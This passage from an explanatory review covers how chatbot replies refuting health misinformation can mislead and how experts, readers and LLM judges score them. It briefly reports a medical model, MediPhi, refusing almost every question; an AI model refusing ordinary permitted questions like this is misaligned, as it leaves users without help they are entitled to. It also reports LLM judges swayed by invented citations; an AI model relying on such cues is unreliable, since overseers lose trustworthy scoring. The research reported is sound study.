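The models saw each falsehood once with a neutral request to identify any incorrect information, and ten more times, each time with a different fallacy attached. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that, with the neutral request, they accepted 46.1% of the falsehoods in discharge notes but only 8.9% of those from Reddit. One false note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, and several models accepted it as ordinary advice.

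The researchers conclude that the style of a claim affects the models more than whether it is correct. The comparison between notes and Reddit posts can't fully establish this, because the two sets contained different falsehoods. Models may have learned the answers to common internet myths, which have often been debunked online, but nobody had debunked a recommendation that a doctor had just made up.

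The fallacies give a cleaner comparison because only the argument around the falsehood changed. Adding that many people supported the statement lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points, from nearly a third to about an eighth. Most other fallacies also lowered it or made little difference. The two that raised it were an endorsement from a senior clinician and a slippery-slope warning that ignoring the statement could have serious medical consequences.

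GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the falsehoods overall, while some small models accepted more than 60%. MediPhi, a medical model, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

A fall in acceptance may not reflect good reasoning. All of the prompts contained misinformation, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, so the study can't show whether the models would also have rejected a true statement because somebody defended it by saying that many people agreed. A fair test would attach the same bad arguments to true statements as well.

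### Faults in the refutation's own reasoning

A chatbot can make the same kinds of mistake in its own replies, including faulty appeals to authority. Relying on experts is often reasonable, especially for readers who can't check the evidence themselves, provided the source deserves trust on the point at issue. An appeal to authority is faulty when it presents an expert's word as conclusive, or applies it to a different question, as sentence 3 of the specimen does.

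Another mistake is to treat a lack of evidence as disproof. Sentence 5, "There is no evidence of side effects", is false as it stands, but a true statement of this kind can still be a bad reason. Its value depends on how likely researchers were to find the effect if it existed. Suppose a trial gives a vaccine to 30,000 people and none of them has a particular reaction:

| If the true rate were | Chance of seeing no cases in 30,000 people |
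|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% |

"Researchers gave the vaccine to 30,000 people and saw no cases" is a much better reason than "there is no evidence", because it lets the reader judge how thoroughly anyone looked. A trial of that size all but rules out a one-in-a-thousand reaction, though it would probably miss a one-in-a-million one.

A chatbot can also reject a conclusion because the argument for it is bad. Suppose a user writes, "My neighbour had the flu shot and didn't catch flu, so it works." The neighbour's case doesn't prove that, since most people don't catch flu in a given winter anyway. But the shot does reduce the risk, so a reply that called the conclusion false would be wrong.

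*Addressing Logical Fallacies In Scientific Reasoning From Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar mistake in models. It tested them on 100 accepted medical statements and 100 environmental ones, all of the form "P leads to Q", and on versions with the parts reversed or negated. The models reliably accepted the original statements but often misjudged the altered ones, such as "No TBI implies no PTSD". A traumatic brain injury (TBI) can lead to post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but so can many other things. Likewise, the flu shot can work even if the user's message gives no good argument for it. The right reply is that the neighbour's winter is weak evidence, and that trials in thousands of people are the reason to believe the shot works.

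## How can a true reply still mislead?

In early 2021 the *Chicago Tribune* ran a story whose headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". The headline was true, and the article said that the cause of death was uncertain. But the headline received 54.9 million views, and most people who saw it on Facebook probably never opened the article.

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated the effect of such headlines in a 2024 study in *Science*. They showed thousands of people the headlines of 130 stories about vaccines and tested how these affected their intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). The extent to which a headline suggested that the vaccine was bad for health reliably predicted its effect. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook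 posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* adds that this held whether or not the headline was true.

The researchers then used these results to predict the effect of 13,206 links that Facebook users viewed in the first three months of 2021. They estimated that links flagged by fact-checkers as misinformation lowered the intention to vaccinate by 0.05 percentage points per user, while unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccine lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

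Almost all of that difference came from reach, since the flagged links received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views. A flagged link discouraged people more when they saw it, so the study doesn't show that a misleading truth does more harm to its reader than a lie. The Facebook figures are also predictions about intentions rather than beliefs. But a fact-checker who looked only for false statements would have passed the *Tribune* headline, and would pass a chatbot's reply with the same fault.

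### What counts as misleading

Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, judges public messages by what readers conclude, as the non-misleading criterion does. A message misleads to the extent that the interpretation it encourages differs from the one that the evidence and context support, whether or not its statements are true. Yi applied this to 2,216 messages that fact-checkers had investigated, about 14% of them on health, and identified a main misleading mechanism in 2,052:

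| Mechanism | Share |
|---|---|
| A conclusion that the evidence doesn't support | 24.8% |
| Exaggeration, including of numbers | 22.8% |
| Omission or selective presentation | 17.6% |
| Invented or altered content | 16.1% |
| Real content in the wrong context | 11.2% |
| Words or actions attributed to the wrong person | 7.5% |

Only about one message in six relied mainly on invention, even though fact-checkers tend to pick claims that look false.

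Other researchers define misleading content by its text. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) look for signs of manipulation in a headline or claim, whoever published it. One of their examples is the *Tribune* headline, which implied that the vaccine had caused the death when there was no evidence of that. This definition is easy to apply because a rater needs only the text. But the same words can mislead one audience and inform another, as WHO's use of "airborne" did.

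Van der Linden and colleagues leave intent to deceive out of their definition of "misleading" because it is hard to prove. Intent would be an even worse test for chatbots. Sentence 6 of the specimen reply, "The vaccine can halve your risk of flu", leaves the same impression whether it came from a careful doctor, a vaccine salesman or a language model.

Defining the criterion by how readers interpret a reply is also difficult because somebody will misread almost anything. Researchers therefore have to specify the audience, such as adults without medical training, and decide how many misreadings are too many.

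### What a sentence suggests

The philosopher Paul Grice used the word *implicature* for what a speaker suggests without stating it. Readers normally assume that a writer has included what is relevant and left out nothing important. When a sentence doesn't seem to fit that assumption, they look for an explanation that makes it fit.

Suppose a pregnant user asks whether the flu shot is safe for her, and a chatbot replies, "The flu shot is safe for most adults." The reply is true, but she may well conclude that pregnant women are the exception, because she would expect the chatbot to say yes if the shot were safe for her. Doctors do recommend the injected vaccine to pregnant women, so a better reply would be "Yes, the injected vaccine is safe in pregnancy."

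To tell whether a sentence states something or only suggests it, we can add words that deny it and check for a contradiction. "The flu shot is safe for most adults" only suggests that pregnant women are an exception, because we can add "including pregnant women" without contradiction. Scoring the reply statement by statement would miss this misleading suggestion, because the reply's only statement is true.

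Sentence 3 of the specimen, "The CDC says the vaccine is safe", can mislead in the same way. Readers expect an answer to be relevant, so many will assume the CDC was addressing the claim about flu.

A true reply can mislead by leaving something out, because readers assume that it includes whatever would change their minds. Suppose a user claims that the flu shot gives complete protection, and a chatbot answers, "That is false. Two-thirds of the older people in hospital with flu last winter had had the shot." The verdict is right and the figure could easily be true, but the reader may decide that the shot is useless because the reply doesn't say what share of all older people had had it.

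The missing context is how many older people had the shot. Suppose 800 out of 1,000 had it. If flu puts 1 in 100 of the vaccinated and 2 in 100 of the unvaccinated in hospital, there will be 8 vaccinated patients and 4 unvaccinated ones. Two-thirds of the patients had the shot even though it halved the risk. A better reply would say that the shot doesn't protect everyone, but people who had it were half as likely to end up in hospital.

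### Half of what?

Sentence 6 has a similar gap. "Halve" describes a relative change, which means nothing to a reader who doesn't know the starting risk. Here are two winters in which the sentence would be true:

| | Bad winter | Mild winter |
|---|---|---|
| Unvaccinated people who catch flu | 10 in 100 | 2 in 100 |
| Vaccinated people who catch flu | 5 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Cases prevented per 100 people vaccinated | 5 | 1 |
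| People vaccinated for each case prevented | 20 | 100 |

The benefit is five times as large in the bad winter, but "halve your risk" describes both winters. The word "can" is accurate, because the vaccine halves the risk in some seasons and does less in others, but a reader may mistake the best case for the usual one. A clearer sentence would be "In a winter when 10 in 100 unvaccinated people catch flu, a well-matched vaccine might cut that to about 5 in 100."

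Absolute numbers can also mislead. "The shot lowers your risk by only one percentage point" is true of the mild winter, but it makes the vaccine sound pointless. Vaccinating 10 million people would still prevent 100,000 cases. The word "only" adds a judgement that the number doesn't support.

Mixing relative and absolute risks is worse. A reply might say that the shot halves the risk of flu and that a serious allergic reaction affects about one person in a million. Readers can't compare these figures without knowing the original risk of flu. Giving both per million people vaccinated is fairer and, in this case, makes the vaccine look better, with 10,000 to 50,000 fewer cases of flu and about one serious allergic reaction.

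Guidelines for evidence-based health information already recommend giving numbers like these. In *Evaluating evidence-based health information from generative AI using a cross-sectional study*, Rebitschek, Carella and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots supply them for mammography and the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. Raters scored the answers on criteria such as whether they stated benefits and harms in numbers, named the group that a probability applies to, and described the quality of the evidence.

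In the first of two studies, the researchers sent 2,160 prompts to three models from 2024. Some prompts were vague questions about advantages, while others were requests for an absolute effect. The more exact prompts got better answers, but even with those, ChatGPT and Gemini scored less than half the available marks, and Mistral's Le Chat scored only somewhat higher.

In the second study, 300 adults put up to four questions of their own to one of the models. Without help, they got answers that earned about 17% of the marks on one scale and 13% on the other. The answers improved moderately when people were given a one-line reminder to ask about the options, their advantages and risks, and how likely each was.

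Those scores exaggerate the problem a little. The researchers had told participants to find out about screening in general, but 18 of the 27 marks on the second scale depended on information about a specific test. Pairs of raters also agreed only modestly in the first study (kappas of about 0.4), so a third rater settled the disagreements. The models are old, though Rebitschek and colleagues saw no sign that developers were training newer ones on these guidelines. A refutation also doesn't need all the information that a person deciding about screening needs, but if it mentions the size of a benefit, it should give the starting risk.

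### Words that readers take differently

Some phrases mislead because readers and experts understand them differently. The table gives three examples, and a fourth that misleads because of its sentence structure.

| Problem | Faulty sentence | What a reader may conclude | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No evidence that" | There is no evidence that this herbal tea harms unborn babies. | Researchers have checked, and it is safe. | Nobody has tested this tea in pregnancy, so we don't know whether it is safe. |
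| Vague frequency | Serious allergic reactions to the flu shot are rare. | Perhaps one person in a hundred has one. | About one dose in a million causes a serious allergic reaction. |
| Technical term | In the trial, 300 people had adverse events after the vaccine. | The vaccine harmed 300 people. | In the trial, 300 people had some kind of health problem after the vaccine, and so did 300 in the equally large group that had a dummy injection. |
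| False balance | Doctors say antibiotics don't cure flu, but some patients recover soon after taking them. | It's worth trying antibiotics. | Antibiotics don't cure flu, because they act on bacteria and flu is a virus. Most people who recover after taking them would have recovered anyway. |

Readers can't tell from the phrase "no evidence that" whether anyone has looked for any, and will often guess from the subject. "No evidence that it harms you" sounds reassuring, while "no evidence that it works" sounds like a dismissal.

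Words like "rare" have official definitions that few readers know. In European medicine leaflets, a "rare" side effect affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 people, and a "common" one between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Someone who reads that headaches are a "common" side effect might expect to get one, although at least 90 in 100 people don't.

The most troublesome technical term in the specimen is "flu". Doctors use it to mean infection with an influenza virus, but in everyday speech people use it for any illness with a fever and aching limbs, and even for stomach bugs. A user who claims that the shot gave her flu may mean only that she spent the next day in bed, which is quite possible. A reply of "This is false" would then deny something that happened to her. A readability score would not detect this problem, because "flu" is short and familiar. The reply needs to separate the two meanings: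 "The shot can't infect you with flu, but it can make you feel feverish and achy for a day or two."

False balance is a kind of implicature. When a writer presents two positions side by side, readers assume that both deserve the space. The sentence about antibiotics contains no false statement, but it gives a coincidence the same standing as the reason the drugs can't work.

### Stretching the results of a study

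Refutations often summarise research in a way that can make a finding sound broader than the study allows. For example, a reply might say "Vitamin D does not prevent fractures" because supplements didn't reduce fractures in a large American trial. But the participants were generally healthy older adults, and most weren't short of vitamin D. The reply might persuade someone with a deficiency to stop taking a supplement she needs. It could instead say "Vitamin D supplements did not prevent fractures in generally healthy older adults", which is only a few words longer.

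Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for three ways in which a summary can stretch a result:

- It turns a finding about the people in a study into a statement about a whole group.
- It changes the past tense to the present, so that "reduced" becomes "reduces".
- It turns a finding into a recommendation.

Researchers collected 4,900 summaries from ten AI models and compared them with the original abstracts and articles. One abstract reported that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide, which it specified, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. It also reported that the drug had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients, without mentioning the doses or the 26-week period.

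The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts, and how many of the models' summaries of them, contained at least one broad conclusion of these kinds.

| Text | Plain request for a summary | Request that also warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | n/a |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Most models did worse when told not to introduce inaccuracies, and nobody knows why. Claude was the exception, and across all the tests its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals. The researchers also compared some of the models with experts who summarise medical articles for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

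Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether each broader conclusion was justified, and some must have been. "The flu vaccine reduces the risk of flu" is a present-tense statement about people in general, and many trials support it. The same sentence would be an overstatement if it were based on one small study. Their measure therefore identifies summaries that make broader claims than their sources. This is a good reason to check a summary, but it does not prove that the summary misleads.

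All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Better with Experience*, tested newer ones on a related task, writing short corrections for 1,200 misleading health posts on X. An LLM judge checked whether each correction cited relevant evidence and, if so, whether it represented that evidence correctly. Averaged over text, image and video posts, 93% of Grok 4.3's corrections cited relevant evidence but only 76% also represented it correctly, so nearly a fifth of those with relevant evidence misrepresented it. Corrections that X users had written for the same posts did worse, with 75% citing relevant evidence and 54% also representing it correctly.

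DeVerna and colleagues suggest a reason to expect this from chatbots in general. Readers like short, simple answers, and shortening guidance tends to remove the conditions attached to it.

### Does repeating a false claim spread it?

A true reply might also mislead by repeating the claim it refutes. A writer usually has to state a claim to refute it, and people tend to believe what they have heard before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. According to *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, it occurs in people aged 5 to 80 and with material including trivia, headlines and advertising. If a reply repeats "the flu shot gives you the flu", readers might later remember the claim, forget that it was false, and believe it more than if they had never read the reply. This is called the familiarity backfire effect.

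The best-known evidence for this came from an unpublished study of a flyer that listed myths and facts about the flu vaccine. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* reports that half an hour after reading the flyer, people misremembered many of the myths as facts, and their attitudes to the vaccine had worsened. A 2017 experiment with 120 people found that a list of myths and facts about vaccines strengthened false beliefs a week later. By 2017, many guides were advising writers to avoid repeating myths.

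The effect has not replicated well. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated the 2017 experiment with 380 people and found that no format increased misconceptions. It added a group that saw ten myths labelled as myths, with no facts to replace them. A backfire caused by familiarity should have appeared in that group, but none did.

A correction should be most likely to backfire among people who have never heard the false claim, since it introduces them to it. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* tested this with invented events and generally found no backfire, even after a week. When readers had reason to distrust the correction, their ratings showed no backfire, but their open-ended answers did. Suspicion of the source seems a more likely cause of this than familiarity with the claim.

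Repeating a false claim can still make it more believable. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* cites an experiment in which this happened even with headlines labelled as false. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* suggests that people may store "the vaccine is dangerous" in memory with a separate tag meaning "not", and that the tag can fade first. The same review accepts that corrections rarely backfire, and says the main risk is repeating a falsehood without clearly contradicting it. A refutation that gives a reason leaves the reader with more to remember than a tag. Repetition may even help, as the title of *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* indicates.

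Current advice differs in emphasis. The FrameWorks Institute warned in 2026 that refuting a claim directly makes it more familiar, and recommended starting with what is accurate. Van der Linden and colleagues advise writers to repeat a falsehood only when correcting it, briefly and less prominently than the correction. They also report that it makes no difference whether the myth or the fact comes first.

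A refutation should state the claim once, reject it clearly and explain why. The specimen is too cautious about stating the claim. It begins "This is false" without saying what "this" is, so someone who sees a screenshot of the reply without the question can't tell what it denies. "No, the flu shot can't give you the flu" would be clearer, and the evidence gives little reason to worry about repeating the claim.

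### Asking readers what they believe

The criterion concerns what readers conclude, so the most direct test is to ask them. Yi's definition is also about readers, but a language model drafted the "likely reader interpretation" of each message and people then checked it. No sample of ordinary readers reported what they concluded.

A proper test of the specimen would start with a list of things that a reader should and shouldn't believe afterwards. For example:

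- The injected vaccine can infect me with flu. (false)
- I may feel feverish the day after the shot. (true)
- If I feel feverish the next day, the shot has given me flu. (false)
- Of every 100 people who have the shot, how many does it save from catching flu this winter? (a number, which depends on the season)

The researchers would then randomly assign people to read the specimen, a repaired version of it, or an unrelated text. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* is a useful model for the timing. Its participants answered a few questions before reading, a longer set immediately afterward, and the longer set again a week later. That study used seven questions to measure each belief or intention, because answers to a single question are often unreliable.

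The third group, which reads an unrelated text, helps distinguish a reply that causes a mistake from one that fails to correct it. Suppose 40 of 100 people who read the specimen think that a fever after the shot means flu, compared with 15 of 100 who read the repaired version and 38 of 100 who read the unrelated text. The specimen hardly changed what its readers believed, but it is still at fault for failing to correct a mistake they already held.

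Readers should first explain in their own words what the reply told them, before they see any list of statements that could suggest answers. The experiments on standalone corrections show that open answers can reveal something rating scales miss. Asking separately what the reply suggested and what the reader believes also helps, because someone who distrusts vaccines may understand a reply perfectly and still reject it, which isn't a problem with the wording.

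Experts should rate the same reply before they see these results, marking each sentence they expect readers to misunderstand. Where experts and readers disagree, either may be right to worry. Experts may overlook a word like "flu" because they know what it means. Readers can't complain about missing information they don't know exists, so somebody with medical knowledge has to notice the omission and write a question that exposes it.

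Asking several hundred people about every reply would be slow, so a model that could predict their conclusions would be useful. Yi gave five models each message with a short description of its context and asked for the likely reader interpretation. Depending on the model, between 84% and 97% of answers fully matched the reference interpretation, with Claude Fable 5 the best. But GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to write the reference interpretations before people checked them, so a match shows agreement with those checkers rather than with the public.

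The models were much worse at identifying *how* a message misled. Claude Fable 5 did best, with an average F1 score of 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The models also had trouble recognising messages that weren't misleading, with a best F1 score of 0.39. That score is uncertain because the set contained very few such messages, but a model that labels messages misleading too readily would flag good replies as well as bad ones. For now, it would be sensible to have a model draft the list of possible misreadings and people show which ones happen.

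### A checklist for replies

A writer who can't run an experiment can at least check a reply for known faults. Fu and colleagues provide a good starting list. They took 4,874 corrections that X users had rated helpful, each addressing a health post. Two experts read 200 of them and grouped the posts' faults into nine categories, plus one for everything else. GPT-4.1 then sorted the remaining cases. The categories describe misleading posts, but a refutation can have the same faults, often in the opposite direction.

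| What misleads in posts | What to check in a reply |
|---|---|
| Misleading statistics | Does each number come with a starting risk, a group of people and a period? |
| Exaggerated vaccine risks | Does the reply play down real side effects? |
| Unsupported claims of cause | Does it say "prevents" or "causes" when the study only found that two things occur together? |
| Stories of hidden cures or cover-ups | Does it point to public evidence, or just call the claim a conspiracy theory? |
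| Official statements out of context | Does it report what the agency said, when, and about what? |
| Misuse of scientific evidence | Does it keep the limits of the study it cites? |
| Old or mismatched pictures and videos | If the claim relies on a picture, does the reply say where the picture came from? |
| Wrong medical explanations | Would a reader with no training understand the explanation correctly? |
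| Bad health advice | Could somebody come to harm by acting on the reply? |

The specimen fails the first check because of sentence 6 and the second because of sentence 5. Sentence 5 is false as well as misleading, though some writers may be tempted to keep a sentence like it because admitting side effects could reduce acceptance of the vaccine.

The list has no separate category for false balance, vague words like "rare" or the phrase "no evidence that". These faults are typical of cautious writers, and people who spread rumours on X seldom need them. A chatbot that hedges is more likely to use them than to invent a cover-up, so anyone checking a chatbot's replies should add them to the table.

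## Who should score a refutation, and how?

Experts, ordinary readers, LLM judges and text formulas (calculations on the words of a reply) can all score a refutation, but some take much longer than others. In *Fact-Checking Large Language Model Responses to a Health Care Prompt* (Ryan, Davoren and Elwyn, 2026), three pharmacists checked a chatbot's advice to a woman who thought she might be pregnant while taking isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. The pharmacists took 18 minutes on average, while GPT-4o, which had written the advice, took 42 seconds.

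At 18 minutes each, 1,000 replies would take one expert 300 hours to score. An LLM judge would cost very little. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) lists April 2026 prices for 21 models, from $0.15 to $5 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input. If each reply and its instructions come to 1,000 tokens, scoring all 1,000 replies would cost between $0.15 and $5, plus a little for the verdicts.

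But GPT-4o's check missed an important conflict in its advice, even when the researchers asked it to look for contradictions. The advice said in one place to stop isotretinoin after a positive pregnancy test and in another to stop immediately, which is what the pharmacists wanted.

| Scorer | Cost of scoring 1,000 replies | Agreement | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | About 300 hours per expert | Two doctors agree on roughly three-quarters of yes/no items | Overlooking a false statement in a mostly correct reply |
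| Ordinary readers | Little per vote, but each reply needs many votes | Often too few votes for a result | Approving a reply that its source doesn't support |
| LLM judges | Cents to a few dollars | About as close to doctors as doctors are to one another | Believing invented citations |
| Text formulas | Almost nothing | Perfect, because the same text always gets the same score | Ignoring whether the reply is true |

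### How much of the agreement is luck?

Two raters who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if neither reads the replies. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two experts each pass or fail 100 replies. In one batch about half the replies are good, and in the other nearly all are.

| | Half good | Nearly all good |
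|---|---|---|
| Both experts pass the reply | 40 | 78 |
| Both fail it | 40 | 2 |
| Only the first expert passes it | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second expert passes it | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 79% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |

In the batch where nearly all the replies are good, each expert passes 88 of the 100. If they chose which ones to pass at random, both would pass a reply 77.4% of the time (0.88 × 0.88) and both would fail it 1.4% of the time (0.12 × 0.12). They would therefore agree about 79% of the time by chance, barely less than their actual agreement of 80%. The scoring is meant to identify bad replies, and the experts hardly ever agree on which those are.

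Careful raters can still get a low kappa when a batch has few bad replies, because they have little chance to show that they can spot one. Researchers should therefore publish kappa with the four counts it is calculated from.

*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of OpenAI's medical chatbot test HealthBench, reports typical figures for agreement between doctors judging chatbots. Two physicians judged whether replies met 911 yes/no criteria and agreed on 75.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.51.

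Chance agreement also makes LLM judges look more accurate than they are. *MAM-AI* (2026) compared five of them with physicians on 6,853 HealthBench items, 77% of which the physicians had marked as met. A judge that always answered "met" would agree with the physicians about 77% of the time but have a kappa of zero. Of the actual judges, GPT-5 was too strict, marking nearly 19 percentage points fewer items as met than the physicians did, while the largest open models were too lenient. Leniency is the more worrying fault for refutations, so it's worth checking separately how often a judge fails the items that experts fail.

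### What experts disagree about and what they miss

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 doctors, who disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences between individual doctors, such as how harsh or lenient they were, explained only 2.4% of the variation in marks. Doctors mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies and split over the ones in between.

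Missing context or ambiguous wording in the user's question more than doubled the odds that raters disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. This suggests that telling raters who is asking and what the reply is for would be an easy way to reduce disagreement. Most of the disagreement would remain, though, since even missing context explained only about 3% of it.

Experts can also agree because they have overlooked the same error. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, tested this on 541 chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. Medical professionals, trainees and AI researchers marked errors section by section, and GPT-5 separately did the same. If the human reviewers disagreed, or GPT-5 flagged something they had not, the section usually went to an adjudicator for a final decision. Some adjudicators were medical experts, and others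 were fact-checkers who looked up published sources.

A single first reader caught 21% of the errors and GPT-5 caught 71%, using the medical experts' decisions as the standard. The experts upheld 87% of the errors that the readers marked and 90% of those GPT-5 marked.

The comparison favours GPT-5, because its flags helped determine which sections the adjudicators saw. GPT-5 caught fewer errors in fresh runs, though still far more than one reader did. The adjudicators also read the earlier comments before deciding, so a persuasive but mistaken comment could have swayed them.

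Even so, the first readers' marks would have made a poor reference standard, because a standard that misses most of the errors can make a good detector look useless. The first readers had all agreed on an error in only six sections. GPT-5 found five of the six, but 98% of its alarms would have counted as false against that standard.

Adjudication didn't end the disagreement either. When two medical experts ruled on the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of kappa, was only 0.05. Alpha corrects for chance agreement, which was high because the batch was again lopsided, this time with errors in nearly all the sections. Pairs of fact-checkers agreed 67% of the time.

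When every section of a one- or two-section answer contained an error, readers still most often rated the whole answer "fully accurate". This is a reason to distrust the single accuracy mark out of ten that Güvercin and colleagues' experts gave each response.

### What happened to the notes that voters liked

The best evidence about readers as scorers comes from Community Notes on X. Users write notes to correct misleading posts, other users vote on whether each note is helpful, and X shows a note to everyone only if it gets enough support. The voters are volunteers, so they probably care more about corrections than most readers do.

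In *Beyond the Crowd*, Wu and colleagues collected 30,791 English notes on health posts, published up to August 2025. The median wait was 10.4 hours for a post's first note and another 7.2 hours for a verdict on it, and 87.9% of the notes never got enough votes for a verdict. The researchers then built a test set of 1,268 notes with working links. Voters had rated half of these helpful and half not helpful.

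Their system, CrowdNotes+, writes notes and scores them. The scoring has three gates, and a note that fails one goes no further:

1. **Relevance:** does at least one cited source help readers assess the post?
2. **Correctness:** does the note represent its sources without distorting them?
3. **Helpfulness:** does the note help readers understand or evaluate the post?

GPT-4.1 judges relevance and correctness. For helpfulness, the researchers trained a small medical model on the votes of X users. If R, C and H stand for passing the three gates, the chance of passing them all is

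P(R, C, H) = P(R) × P(C | R) × P(H | R, C)

where the bar means "given that". P(C | R), for example, is the share of relevant notes that are also correct.

Voters had rated 634 of the notes helpful. Converting the published percentages back into counts shows where the gates stopped them:

| Gate | Notes still in | Share of all 634 | Stopped here | Pass rate at this gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 566 | 89.27% | 68 | 89.3% |
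| Correctness | 477 | 75.24% | 89 | 84.3% |
| Helpfulness | 464 | 73.19% | 13 | 97.3% |

Multiplying the pass rates gives 0.893 × 0.843 × 0.973, or about 0.73. So more than a quarter of the notes that voters liked failed, nearly all because of their sources. One responded to a post falsely claiming that the American Heart Association had said 90% of vaccinated people had irreversible heart damage. The note linked to general information about heart disease that didn't mention COVID-19 vaccines.

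Two experts studied the 89 notes that failed on correctness and found three recurring faults: claims that the notes' sources didn't support, distorted or selective reporting of those sources, and conclusions that were too broad. Wu and colleagues conclude that voters often reward fluent writing over factual rigour.

According to the counts, voters approve badly sourced notes, but fluency may not be the reason. Voters may not have opened the links, or may have known from elsewhere that a note was right. To test whether fluency matters, researchers could show people polished and clumsy versions of the same note, each with a good source and with a bad one, and see which change affects the votes.

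### Do the gates work?

The correctness gate measures whether a note is faithful to its sources. GPT-4.1 receives the note and the 512-token passage from each source that best matches the post, then judges whether the note distorts any of these passages. Like the judge that Anik and colleagues used, it can therefore pass a false note that matches a false source. It can also fail a true note that cites a useless page. For example, a denial of the heart-damage post might be accurate whatever its link shows.

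The human check on these two gates was weak. Three graduate students read GPT-4.1's decision and reasoning in 100 relevance cases and 100 correctness cases, then said whether they were acceptable. The majority endorsed all 100 relevance decisions and 99 of the correctness decisions, but people who judged the notes without seeing the model's answer would probably have agreed with it less often.

GPT-4.1 wrote some of the notes it judged. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warned of self-enhancement bias, meaning that a model may favour its own answers. The results show no sign of gross favouritism. When the models found their own evidence, 79.2% of GPT-4.1's notes passed all three gates, slightly fewer than the 81.2% for o3, another OpenAI model. Human annotators ranked the two in the same order, preferring o3's notes to the original human ones in 87% of comparisons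 and GPT-4.1's in 77%. A smaller bias could still have helped both OpenAI models. *JHealthBench-L* addresses this problem by also reporting a model's rank under a second judge whenever the first judge comes from the same developer as the model.

The helpfulness gate has a different weakness. The researchers trained its judge to predict votes and, as expected, it stopped only 13 of the 477 notes that reached it from the group voters liked, but 246 of the 281 from the group they disliked. If voters reward fluency, the judge may have learned to reward it too.

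The judge may even have seen many of the test notes during training. Of the 742 disliked notes, Wu and colleagues appear to have used 542 to train the judge and put 634 in the test set, so at least 434 would have to be in both. They write that no note content leaked into the evaluation, which is hard to reconcile with those counts.

### LLM judges and the look of authority

A false reply is most likely to fool an LLM judge when it cites impressive references. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) took 500 factual questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and added invented citations to the wrong one, such as a study by a "Dr. Smith at MIT". In a separate test, they worded the wrong answers confidently and the right ones hesitantly. The table shows how often each judge chose the right answer.

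| Judge | Wrong answer has invented citations | Same, with a warning in the instructions | Wrong answer sounds confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 91% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71% | 83% | 92% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51% | 75% | 93% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the citations made Gemma 4 useless as a judge. Ignorance of the subject probably doesn't explain this, because all three models did well in the confidence test, which used questions from the same collection. Warning the judge about the bias beforehand helped a lot, while asking it to review its decision afterwards helped less. Claude corrected 62 of its 106 mistakes with the warning and 28 with the review. In a typical failed review, it identified the citation as invented but still reported no bias in its choice.

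Confident wording had much less effect. It may matter more when a judge has no clearly wrong answer to reject. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites earlier work in which LLM judges penalised expressions of uncertainty. Such a judge might mark down a refutation for correctly calling a claim "unproven".

Real citations can also sway a judge. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 choices between pairs of answers to scientific questions. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points when researchers chose, and by 5.2 to 7.5 points when four LLM judges did. Only the researchers could open the sources. A longer list of citations, unlike a more varied one, made the researchers slightly less likely to choose an answer.

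References don't always raise an answer's score. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found that adding genuine references to otherwise unchanged answers did not raise the scores GPT-4o-mini gave them, and the model often called the references unnecessary. In Yin and colleagues' test, references made a wrong answer look better supported than the right one beside it, which is closer to what happens when a chatbot invents a study.

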